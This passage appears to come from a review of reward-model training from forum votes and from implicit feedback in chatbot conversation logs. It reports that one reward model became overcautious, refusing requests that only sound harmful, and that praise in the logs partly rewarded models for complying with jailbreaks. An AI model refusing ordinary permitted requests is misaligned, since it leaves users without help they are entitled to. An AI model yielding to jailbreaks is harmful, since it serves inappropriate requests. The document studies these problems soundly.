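The main experiment used about 15 million pairs collected from Stack Exchange to train models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. The models' loss was tracked on 12 sets of test pairs during training.

| Type of test | What the reward model has to do | Result of adding more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject answers that look good but contain planted errors, miss the point or are incomplete | All three sizes improved |
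| Objective (6 sets) | Pick the correct answer in coding, mathematics, science and following instructions | 1.5B improved on none; 7B improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones; 72B improved on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Agree with Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No size kept improving, and some results got worse |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. The 72-billion-parameter model showed a similar trend on the objective tests. Each doubling takes twice as many new votes as the one before, so even a forum as large as Stack Exchange has enough votes for only a few more doublings.

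Votes on Stack Exchange can teach a model to spot factual errors partly because voters there can check answers more easily than voters often can elsewhere. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can follow the proof. The difference between model sizes suggests another reason. Before it sees any votes, a large language model already knows a good deal of mathematics and programming, more than a small model does, and the votes may mainly teach it to use this knowledge when it scores an answer.

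The training loss of the largest model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a moment of epiphany, in which the model learned a more general representation of people's preferences, but one training run is weak evidence for that. When they later used partly trained versions as starting points for other reward models, the version trained on 5 million pairs already gave most of the benefit.

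### Length, and the missing trend

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results on subjective tests to how the models learned about length. They split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won and 57% of those where the shorter one won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

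Longer answers win more often on Stack Exchange, but the model at first favored them more strongly than the votes did. It then spent most of its training learning the exceptions. A reward model trained on a small set of votes may never learn these exceptions, so a developer with little data has more reason to correct for length separately.

According to the researchers, agreement stopped rising in the subjective tests because the models came to favor long answers less, while the people and the GPT-4 judge still liked them. To check this, the researchers had WorldPM pick the best of 256 answers that another model had written to each prompt. As training continued, it picked shorter ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose instructions tell an LLM judge to value concise answers, the largest model's picks kept getting better until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions do not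 mention concision, its picks were best after only 0.6 million.

The researchers also corrected the subjective tests for style by attributing as much of each judgement as possible to length and formatting. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted the judgements of Arena users and trained annotators better than the 7-billion-parameter model did, but it was no better at predicting GPT-4's judgements.

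So style explains only part of the result. Even after the correction, adding more votes didn't steadily improve predictions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as an open question. The correction also hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, who followed detailed guidelines. If length had little influence on their judgements, it can't explain why adding votes didn't make those judgements easier to predict.

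Noisy labels are another possible explanation, since Arena users sometimes choose wrong answers, including a false proof that the researchers show, but this noise would limit every reward model, however it was trained. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted 65.5% of Arena users' choices after training on about 800,000 conventional comparisons, and 62.8% after training on 800,000 pairs of votes. On this test, which is the closest to real chatbot use, about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators were enough to reach 62.1%, nearly the same accuracy as with the votes.

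A simpler explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want partly different things. Both groups dislike wrong or irrelevant answers, and a model can learn this from its first few hundred thousand votes. After that, it mostly learns preferences particular to Stack Exchange voters, which may not help it predict anyone else's. This explanation fits the early plateau better than style alone does. If so, the disagreement over length is just the difference between the groups that is easiest to measure.

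Research outside chatbots also shows that popularity and expert judgement differ. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and real decisions about them, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, prizes, and editors' selections. For academic papers, they ranked written criteria by how well each predicted citations, and again by how well it predicted prizes. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. On the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker accepted, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted it somewhat better.

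The same work gives a reason to keep using votes. Spangher and colleagues trained one model directly on the texts and the decisions, and another only on scores for criteria that they could write down or check with a program. For stories in editors' best-of lists, the criteria predicted the selection as well as the direct model. For stories rated by a crowd, they accounted for only 57% of the direct model's advantage over chance. A developer who replaces votes with an LLM judge and a list of instructions may therefore miss qualities that readers recognise but can't easily describe.

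However, part of what a model learns from votes has nothing to do with quality. For upvotes on stories in the subreddit WritingPrompts, the direct model at first had a 79% chance of scoring a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one. Removing the influence of 70 irrelevant cues, such as signs of when a story appeared, lowered this by about 5 points, or around a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. A developer who reports only the 79% figure would overstate how much the model has learned about good writing.

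### How many explicit labels votes can save

WorldPM did better as a starting point for conventional training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each of three sets of comparisons, once starting from WorldPM and once from the ordinary language model. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, UltraFeedback has about 100,000 labeled by GPT-4, and RLHFlow has about 800,000. The table shows the average accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models over 18 tests, after the correction for style.

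| Comparisons used after the votes | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Tests on which WorldPM made the result worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 78.0% | 81.3% | 1 of 18 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 79.6% | 81.0% | 5 of 18 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 82.0% | 82.3% | 7 of 18 |

The gain from training on votes first falls from 3.3 points to 0.3 as the number of comparisons grows. Askell and colleagues had found a similar pattern with far smaller sets. A model trained on votes and then on 7,000 careful comparisons came within a point of one trained on 800,000 comparisons alone. This result is the study's best argument for using votes when a developer has a small budget.

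The average slightly overstates how well votes predict human preferences, because 8 of the 18 tests have objectively correct answers. With HelpSteer2, WorldPM raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on one mathematics test and from 60.8% to 69.3% on one coding test, but only from 64.8% to 66.7% on Arena users' choices. The model trained on RLHFlow without votes reached 68.1% on those choices, so the votes did not make up for HelpSteer2 having fewer comparisons.

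Most of the losses were small. After training on RLHFlow, the model that started from WorldPM was 1.6 points worse on another mathematics test, 1.2 points worse at detecting planted factual errors, and 1.3 points worse on a test with harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on a safety test after training on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain in safety. They also found that WorldPM had become overcautious about requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Stack Exchange voters seldom judge whether a question should be answered at all, so developers would still need explicit labels for this.

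The Qwen team also used WorldPM in its own reinforcement learning. It trained two reward models on internal preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. On internal tests, starting from WorldPM raised the score for coding from 56.6 to 64.5 and for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1, while mathematics and general questions improved by only one or two points. The paper describes a single comparison, scored by LLM judges, but the result shows that the benefit can persist when a policy optimises against the reward model.

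Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check much of a model's mathematics and code with programs, and look up many factual claims. Developers therefore need reward models mainly for matters of taste and judgement, but adding millions of votes brought no clear improvement there. The researchers expect more progress on subjective questions from better annotation than from more forum data.

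### A later test of WorldPM

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, compared a version of WorldPM further trained on UltraFeedback with four other conventional reward models. They used each reward model to train four policies, then tested the policies on 20 benchmarks. Of these five models, WorldPM produced the highest average score for every policy. Its lead over the next-best model ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, but it had 72 billion parameters and the largest of the others had 27 billion, so size alone might explain the difference.

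POLAR, a reward model with only 7 billion parameters, did better than WorldPM in its developers' own tests. It first learned to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, a task for which a computer can produce unlimited examples, and then learned from a set of human rankings. Policies trained with POLAR scored 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than those trained with WorldPM.

POLAR had an unfair advantage because it received a good reference answer to compare each new answer with. But Dou and colleagues also measured each part's contribution for one of the policies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same human rankings, without reference answers or POLAR's pre-training, brought that policy's score to 59.7, compared with 60.5 for WorldPM. With reference answers the score was 60.8, and with the pre-training as well it was 63.2.

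POLAR's pre-training gave a substantial gain without using votes. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also describes a reward model for text that was trained without labels. It learned to score the real continuation of a web page above continuations from other pages. Part of WorldPM's benefit may likewise come from practice at comparing millions of texts rather than from the votes. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by pre-training another model on the same pairs with a different label, such as which answer belonged to the question.

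### From forum answers to a chatbot's answers

A reward model trained on votes learns only from answers written by people, but it is used to score answers written by a language model. Askell and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch in their Reddit data by keeping the better comment in each pair and replacing the worse one with a comment written by a language model. Pre-training on these pairs worked much better than on the original pairs for choosing story endings and somewhat better for comparing summaries, two tasks that involve machine-written text. On ethical questions, which involve no machine-written text, the results were mixed.

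The mixed pairs teach the reward model that human writing is always better than machine writing, which was a fair assumption in 2021 but is often false with today's models. A reward model trained on them could learn to recognise machine-written text and score it lower regardless of its quality.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, avoid this problem by comparing only a model's own answers and using human writing as a guide. Their method, PUGC, works in four steps:

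1. A language model reads a text, such as a forum answer, and writes a question that the text might answer.
2. The same model checks that the text really contains the answer, and drops the question if it does not.
3. The policy writes several answers to the question without seeing the text.
4. A reward model scores the answers with the original text as a reference, and the best and worst become a preference pair.

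The researchers made pairs from 60,000 texts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them with direct preference optimisation. An LLM judge compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. The model won 35.9% of the comparisons, up from 17.1% before training. When the researchers used prompts from UltraFeedback and the same reward model without reference texts, the model won 26.6%.

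The model's win rate was still 31.1% when the reward model scored the answers without the texts, so about half of the 9.4-point difference came from the new questions and the rest from having the right text. With random texts as references, the win rate was only 16.7%, slightly lower than before training. Skipping the check in the second step lowered the win rate to 28.9%. Using a reward model that had never learned to use reference answers had a larger effect, lowering it to 16.1%.

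PUGC did not improve mathematics or coding. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable texts and a reward model that had learned to judge conversation more than reasoning. The gain was also much smaller, at 2.0 points, for a Mistral model with less prior training.

Tan and colleagues say that the texts contain implicit preferences, but this uses the term loosely. An answer shows what its writer knows and thinks worth mentioning, whether or not anyone else liked it. The texts came from a general collection that included web pages, program code and Stack Exchange, and the method ignored votes. A natural next step would be to test whether highly voted answers work better as references than unpopular ones. Votes would then only have to identify a good answer, which they do fairly well, and the reward model would not have to learn the forum's preferences from thousands of comparisons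 between answers with similar vote counts.

Even so, a forum answer is a reply to someone else's question, and its readers never saw what the chatbot would have said. Conversation logs contain reactions to the chatbot's own answers. The reward models in *WildReward* (2026) learned from such logs and matched or beat conventional reward models on several benchmarks.

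## Finding feedback in conversation logs

In conversation logs, users' reactions are mixed in with their other messages to a chatbot. Before training on these reactions, a researcher has to obtain a log, decide which messages count as feedback, and find them. Researchers disagree most about what counts, and their estimates of the share of follow-up messages that contain feedback range from under a fifth to more than nine tenths.

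### The public logs and what their users agreed to

Much of the research relies on two collections of conversations that began in 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gathered one of them through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account if they let the researchers keep the conversation. By May 2024 the collection had about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

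Visitors had to agree twice. The first screen explained that the researchers might collect their messages and technical details, use them for research and product development, and share them with others. A pop-up then asked specifically for permission to publish. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a code. The codes let other researchers link conversations that probably came from the same person.

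WildChat's users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most worked with computers, since they reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. Automatic filters marked more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Despite the users' suspected technical background, 62% of a sample of English conversations were requests for help with writing and only 7% were for help with code.

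Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023. Visitors to their website could talk to one model or compare two in Chatbot Arena. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that the site offered by default. The researchers obtained consent through terms of use that every visitor had to accept, which is weaker than asking separately about publication.

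*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations on this site as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts. A complaint in such a session may be part of a test. The released data also leave out users' votes between models and, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes, contain little other information about the users.

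A browser extension gives users more control. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one that records conversations on several chatbot sites, including ChatGPT, and displays a banner while it does so. The conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can rate or delete them. The extension then uploads the rest for publication. Users can ask for a conversation to be removed later, but other people may already have downloaded it. Few people had installed the extension when the paper was written, and most of ShareLM's 2.3 million conversations come from existing collections, including WildChat, so anyone who combines ShareLM with them has to remove the duplicates.

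The logs are also old. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that daily traffic spiked hugely late in that period and that much of this traffic was not real conversation. One remedy it describes is to use only conversations from before September 2024. The companies that run the popular chatbots have far larger and newer logs, but Zheng and colleagues point out that these companies often keep them private for competitive reasons. Outside researchers therefore mostly study how people reacted to models that have since been replaced.

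### Five types of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count a message as feedback if part of it refers to the model's last answer. They adapted an earlier classification into four negative types and one positive type. The examples below show how the cook with the raspberries might have replied to the advice to crush the fruit and rinse it through a sieve. The last column gives the number of cases one of the researchers found by hand in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

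| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "How do I separate a raspberry into its little beads?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, the beads have to stay whole." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "How long should I rinse them?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thanks, that worked!" | 9 |

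The types differ in how much a developer can learn from them. "That's wrong" marks an answer as bad but doesn't explain why, while a correction describes what a better answer would contain. A rephrased request can provide a preference pair if the next answer is better, but such requests are hard to recognise without reading the whole conversation. Praise is easy to recognise but seldom gives a reason, and it is rare because users have more to gain from correcting a model than from thanking it.

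Requests for clarification are the most ambiguous type of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class them as negative because the answer lacked something the user expected, but they acknowledge that such a question also suggests the model was on the right track. Other researchers treat similar messages as positive. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, propose counting a follow-up question as a sign that the user's goal was met, and only an attempt to fix the answer as negative. *WildReward* likewise describes relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. The cook's question about rinsing could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in another.

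### Why the published frequencies differ

These four results seem to contradict one another, even though three of them come from the same log.

| Source | Log | Basis of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildReward* | WildChat | 10,000 follow-up messages | 17% negative, 1% positive |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | all user messages in conversations with more than one | 26.5% renewed attempts with feedback, 1.3% praise |
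| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 223 conversations | 35% contain feedback |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat | 179 follow-up messages in 34 conversations | 92% contain feedback |

Jin and colleagues count the first message of each conversation, which cannot be feedback because the model has not answered yet. First messages make up 27% of their total. Excluding them, as *WildReward* does, raises renewed attempts with feedback from 26.5% of messages to 36%, and praise to 1.7%. This makes the disagreement between the two papers larger, so their definitions must differ too.

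Jin and colleagues use a broad definition. One of their examples is a user who got 20 themes for a summer camp and asked for 20 more, adding "make them creative". In another, a user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then how its different social classes see the custom. Neither user complained, and the second may have just been curious. *WildReward* counts a message as negative only if it expresses dissatisfaction, for example by pointing out an error, and treats the other 82% as neutral. When its researchers inspected a sample by hand, about 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions related to the previous answer. Adding these to the negative messages gives about 29% of all follow-ups, which is much closer to 36%. The two groups also classified messages with different language models, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

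Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages. That share can be high even when most users never correct the model. Suppose nine people each ask a chatbot two unrelated questions and leave, while a tenth asks for an essay and sends nine requests to revise it. Only 10% of these conversations contain feedback, but half of the 18 follow-up messages do, and so does every message after the second turn. People who got what they wanted have left by then, so the later messages come mainly from those still working on something.

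Liu and colleagues' sample has a similar bias. They labelled every message after the first in each conversation. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. But 29 of these 34 conversations reached a fourth message, whereas only 41% of all WildChat conversations reach a second. Their 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The high rates there, from 58% of second messages to 96% from the fifth onwards, therefore don't measure how common feedback is in general.

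Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic detector on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged feedback in 115,312 conversations, which is 34% of those long enough to contain any but 12% of the full million. A developer estimating how many training examples a log will yield needs the lower figure, because most conversations end after one answer, too early to contain feedback.

In WildChat, an estimated one in six follow-up messages expresses clear dissatisfaction, about one in three asks for a change or addition, and one or two in a hundred express praise. These rates may not hold for current chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found more than twice as much feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in conversations with a 2019 chatbot, and suggest that people talk more naturally to better models and expect more of them. But better models also make fewer mistakes, which gives users less to complain about.

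### How reliably people and models detect feedback

People agree fairly well about which messages contain feedback. Researchers measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Two members of Liu and colleagues' team both labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported 0.65 for whether a message contained feedback. The definition is therefore usable, but careful readers still disagree about a fair number of messages.

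Language models did considerably worse in the early studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to search the conversations that they had labelled by hand. It reported 134 cases of feedback, of which 58 matched the 101 real ones. Its precision, the share of reported cases that were real, was 43%, and its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 58%. It named the right type of feedback in only 38 cases, but it never confused praise with criticism, which would be the most harmful mistake in training.

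Some of the errors were debatable. One user expressed interest in how the chatbot worked and, after a general reply, asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. When the researchers left out the list of feedback types and asked Mixtral only to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched theirs. Its confidence ratings didn't help either, since it gave the top rating to more than 96% of its findings.

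Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and tested it with GPT-4o-mini, using two sets of labels. The easier test contained short extracts that always ended with feedback. The harder test required the model to label every message in a whole conversation.

| Test | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short extracts | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 84.2% | 44.9% |
| Short extracts | Liu and colleagues | 100% | 69.2% |
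| Whole conversations | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Whole conversations | Liu and colleagues | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The perfect precision on short extracts means little because every extract ended in feedback, so the model could not raise a false alarm. On whole conversations, with the new prompt, the model found more of the feedback but also raised more false alarms, and it still missed almost two thirds of the real cases. In the same test, its accuracy was 55.4% when it had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback, but only 41.6% when it had to decide whether there was any feedback. A correct answer to the first question implies a correct answer to the second, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers.

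Such errors also affect the published frequencies. A detector with a precision of 61% and a recall of 36% reports about 59 cases for every 100 real ones, so it makes feedback look rarer than it is. Mixtral overcounted, reporting 134 cases where there were 101. A frequency measured by a language model is hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish the model's precision and recall.

Newer models are probably better at this. *WildReward* used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to choose the neutral label unless there was strong evidence for another. This loses some real feedback but avoids false labels, which is sensible when a log contains far more messages than a developer needs. The researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and reported high accuracy on positive and negative messages, but gave no figure.

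### Praise for harmful answers

Feedback can be misleading even when it is detected perfectly. From each of the two logs, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts whose answers users praised, 1,000 whose answers users criticized and 1,000 at random, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it.

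Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Praised prompts in this log also scored lowest on average for quality, under a separate method that rewards specific and demanding requests. In WildChat they scored highest, perhaps because users there were pleased when a model managed something difficult. Praise therefore means different things in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were testing models, and in WildChat, where they were using them for their own purposes.

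The difference in toxicity is small, and Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the praise came from jailbreaks. But praise makes up only 1 or 2% of messages, so a fairly small group of jailbreakers could supply a noticeable part of it. A developer who rewards every praised answer would then teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Users sometimes criticise a model for responding correctly. *WildReward* describes users who complained after a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. Its researchers used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of some 186,000. These cases seem to be a small share of all complaints, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they sampled and were no more common before criticism than before praise.

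### Behaviour without words

Researchers can also measure some user reactions without reading the messages. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for social conversation. They used simple rules to label each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user wrote back at all. Under others, the user's next message had to have at least 5 words, at least 20 words, or at least 5 words and a tone that a separate program classified as joyful.

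The researchers trained a classifier on each set of labels and used it to choose the best of 20 possible replies. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The chosen replies' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 12 percentage points with the 20-word rule and by 9.5 points with the rule about joy. With the rule about writing back at all, they did no better than the usual replies. The rules based on length or continuation also tended to make the chatbot more confrontational.

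Pang and colleagues call these signals coarse proxies, and a long message could just as well be a tirade. This ambiguity matters more for an assistant than for a companion. In WildChat, the messages that Jin and colleagues identified as renewed attempts with feedback average 272 characters, or roughly 45 words. A typical correction would therefore pass the 20-word test and count as approval of the answer it corrects.

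Other actions in chat programs might also reveal a preference. Regenerating an answer gives the user a second answer to the same prompt, so the two can be compared, but the user may only want more variety. Copying an answer suggests that it was useful, but a programmer has to copy code to find out whether it runs. Editing is more informative, because the edited text is presumably closer to what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues note that Gao and others have derived feedback from users' edits. But some edits add facts that weren't available to the model, such as a colleague's name, and these don't show that the original was badly written.

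WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M record the text of conversations but not these actions. The nearest equivalent is repeating a request without adding anything, which accounts for 4.8% of the messages that Jin and colleagues classified. Research on copying and editing therefore depends on experiments or on companies that can observe them in their own products.

Chang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a June 2026 study. They collected 1,336 question-and-answer tasks from 59 paid workers, recording mouse movements about ten times a second and using a webcam to estimate where the workers were looking. In 695 of the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. The researchers summarised the recordings as features, such as the time spent on each answer and how far down the worker read, and trained a classifier to predict the worker's choice. People tended to read further into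 an answer they liked.

The reported gain in accuracy, from 55% with text alone to 64%, may be inflated. The classifier reached 61% with all the features and 64% with only the 50 most useful, but the researchers picked those 50 using all the data, including the comparisons on which they tested the classifier. Some features also covered the time when workers were marking their preference, which has no equivalent in an ordinary chat. A gain of about 6 points is a safer estimate, though even that comes from a small group of people.

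Mouse data contributed more than webcam data. With the selected features, accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. Mouse movements follow the eyes more closely on long answers, which people have to scroll through, than on short ones, which they can read without moving the mouse. Mouse data is also convenient for developers, since any website can record it. In a smaller test closer to normal chat, workers saw one answer at a time and compared it with the previous one. The classifier correctly predicted 63% of their 248 choices, while a text-only model predicted 52%.

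Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track users without consent. People who type a complaint at least know they have sent it, but few would expect pausing their mouse over a paragraph to produce training data.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Most conversations end without any comment on the last answer. Pang and colleagues treat the ending as a bad sign, assuming that bored or annoyed people leave. Jin and colleagues assume the opposite, that satisfied users often leave because they have what they need, and use this to explain why praise is scarce. Both must be right some of the time. A social chatbot has failed if nobody wants to keep talking to it, but someone who asks how to rinse raspberries should be able to leave after one good answer.

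Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users stay silent when a conversation goes wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than those in the log, examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Often the user left. In other cases the chatbot answered a slightly different question without either side noticing, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the user accepted it.

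The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. The figures also depend on the judge's criteria for failure, which may be stricter than the user's. Potts and Sudhof report that a second model agreed closely with the first when both worked from the same summary of warning signs (a kappa of 0.84), but agreement fell to 0.62 when each read the conversations directly.

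They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original prompts and found far fewer failures. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them. The drop in failures is more informative. It suggests that a user's silence after a current model's answer is more often a good sign than it was in 2023, because more of the answers are good.

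A user's silence is only weak evidence of satisfaction. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, and 80% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones leave without replying. Of every 100 users, 56 leave satisfied and 18 leave dissatisfied, so about 76% of the silent users are satisfied, only slightly more than the 70% among all users. Of the 26 who reply, 12 are dissatisfied, or 46%, compared with 30% of all users. A developer who learned only from written replies would therefore think the model was worse than it is, and one who counted every silence as approval would mislabel about a quarter of the answers that got no reply.

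The real percentages can't be calculated from a log alone, because they depend on what the silent users thought. A company could estimate them by asking a small random sample of these users whether the answer had helped. The replies would be in-product ratings rather than implicit feedback, and some people would ignore the question, but even a few thousand replies could show how much weight to give silence for each kind of request.

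## Training methods that use conversation feedback

Most preference training needs two answers to the same prompt, but a conversation log usually contains one answer and the user's reaction to it. For example, the cook's reply about the raspberry beads shows that the advice to crush the fruit wasn't good enough, but it doesn't include a better answer.

Occasionally a chatbot replaces a poor answer with one that pleases the user, and the two answers form a natural preference pair. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found only 491 such cases in 88,920 conversations drawn from WildChat. Researchers have therefore tried methods that don't need natural pairs. They have trained policies on single answers labelled good or bad, trained a reward model on graded reactions, had language models write the missing answer, and compared a model's predictions with and without the user's reply as input.

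### Single answers labelled good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain.

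In DPO, the reference point for a chosen answer is the rejected one. KTO has no rejected answer, so it uses the average over the policy's own answers:

r = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], and z₀ = the average of r over answers written by the policy

value = λ_good × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good, or λ_bad × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

As before, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β controls how fast the value levels off. *MR-Align* (2025) writes the loss for each answer as λ − value, where λ is the weight for that answer's label. Training therefore makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has already moved from π₀ on its answers in general.

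Developers can set the two weights, λ_good and λ_bad, to suit their data. In the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M, negative examples outnumber positive ones by about 15 to 1. If λ_good is 15 times λ_bad, the two groups have roughly equal influence.

Wrong labels also affect KTO and DPO differently. In DPO, a pair gets the most weight when its label contradicts what the policy has learned. In KTO, the weight is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z₀). This product is 0.25 when u is 0, about 0.10 when u is 2 or −2, and about 0.02 when u is 4 or −4. If the policy has firmly learned that an answer is bad, a mistaken "good" label therefore has little effect. But a correct label on an answer that the policy has badly misjudged also has little effect, and wrong labels have their full effect early in training, when u is close to 0.

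To compare the methods, Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. That is one good example for every ten bad ones, which is close to the imbalance in conversation logs. But the labels in the experiments were much cleaner than those in logs.

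Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained three models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised, taken from their 173,859 examples of feedback. An annotator then compared 100 answers from each model with those of the same model before this training, and preferred the new answers 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time. However, the starting models had only learned to continue text, so part of the gain probably came from training on chatbot answers of any kind. Two openly available reward models also gave much less favorable results. One of them scored the new answers of the two smaller models higher only 31% and 38% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the reward models were poor at evaluating such small models.

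The researchers also ran an initial experiment that trained on the negative examples with KTO. The weak point of this approach is the label, because about a quarter of the negative cases in their hand-labelled sample were requests for clarification. If the cook asks how long to rinse the beads, a single "bad" label makes the whole answer less likely, even though the answer may only have lacked one detail.

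### A reward model trained on graded reactions

*WildReward*, published in February 2026, keeps more of the difference between a mild complaint and an angry one. Its researchers used gpt-oss-120b to sort follow-up messages from WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. They discarded the neutral level, which left four:

1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error or a missed requirement.
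3. The user builds on the answer with evident interest.
4. The user is clearly satisfied.

The final dataset has about 186,000 answers, each with the conversation before it and a reaction level from 1 to 4. The reward model learns by ordinal regression, which turns the four levels into three yes-or-no predictions of whether the reaction is above level 1, 2, and 3.

loss = −Σ_k [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

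reward = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Here y is the recorded level, and 1(y > k) equals 1 if y is above k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the sieve answer, which gives the answer a reward of 2.6. The cook's correction gives y = 2, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.9, or about 1.13, and most of it comes from the middle prediction. The method uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally spaced.

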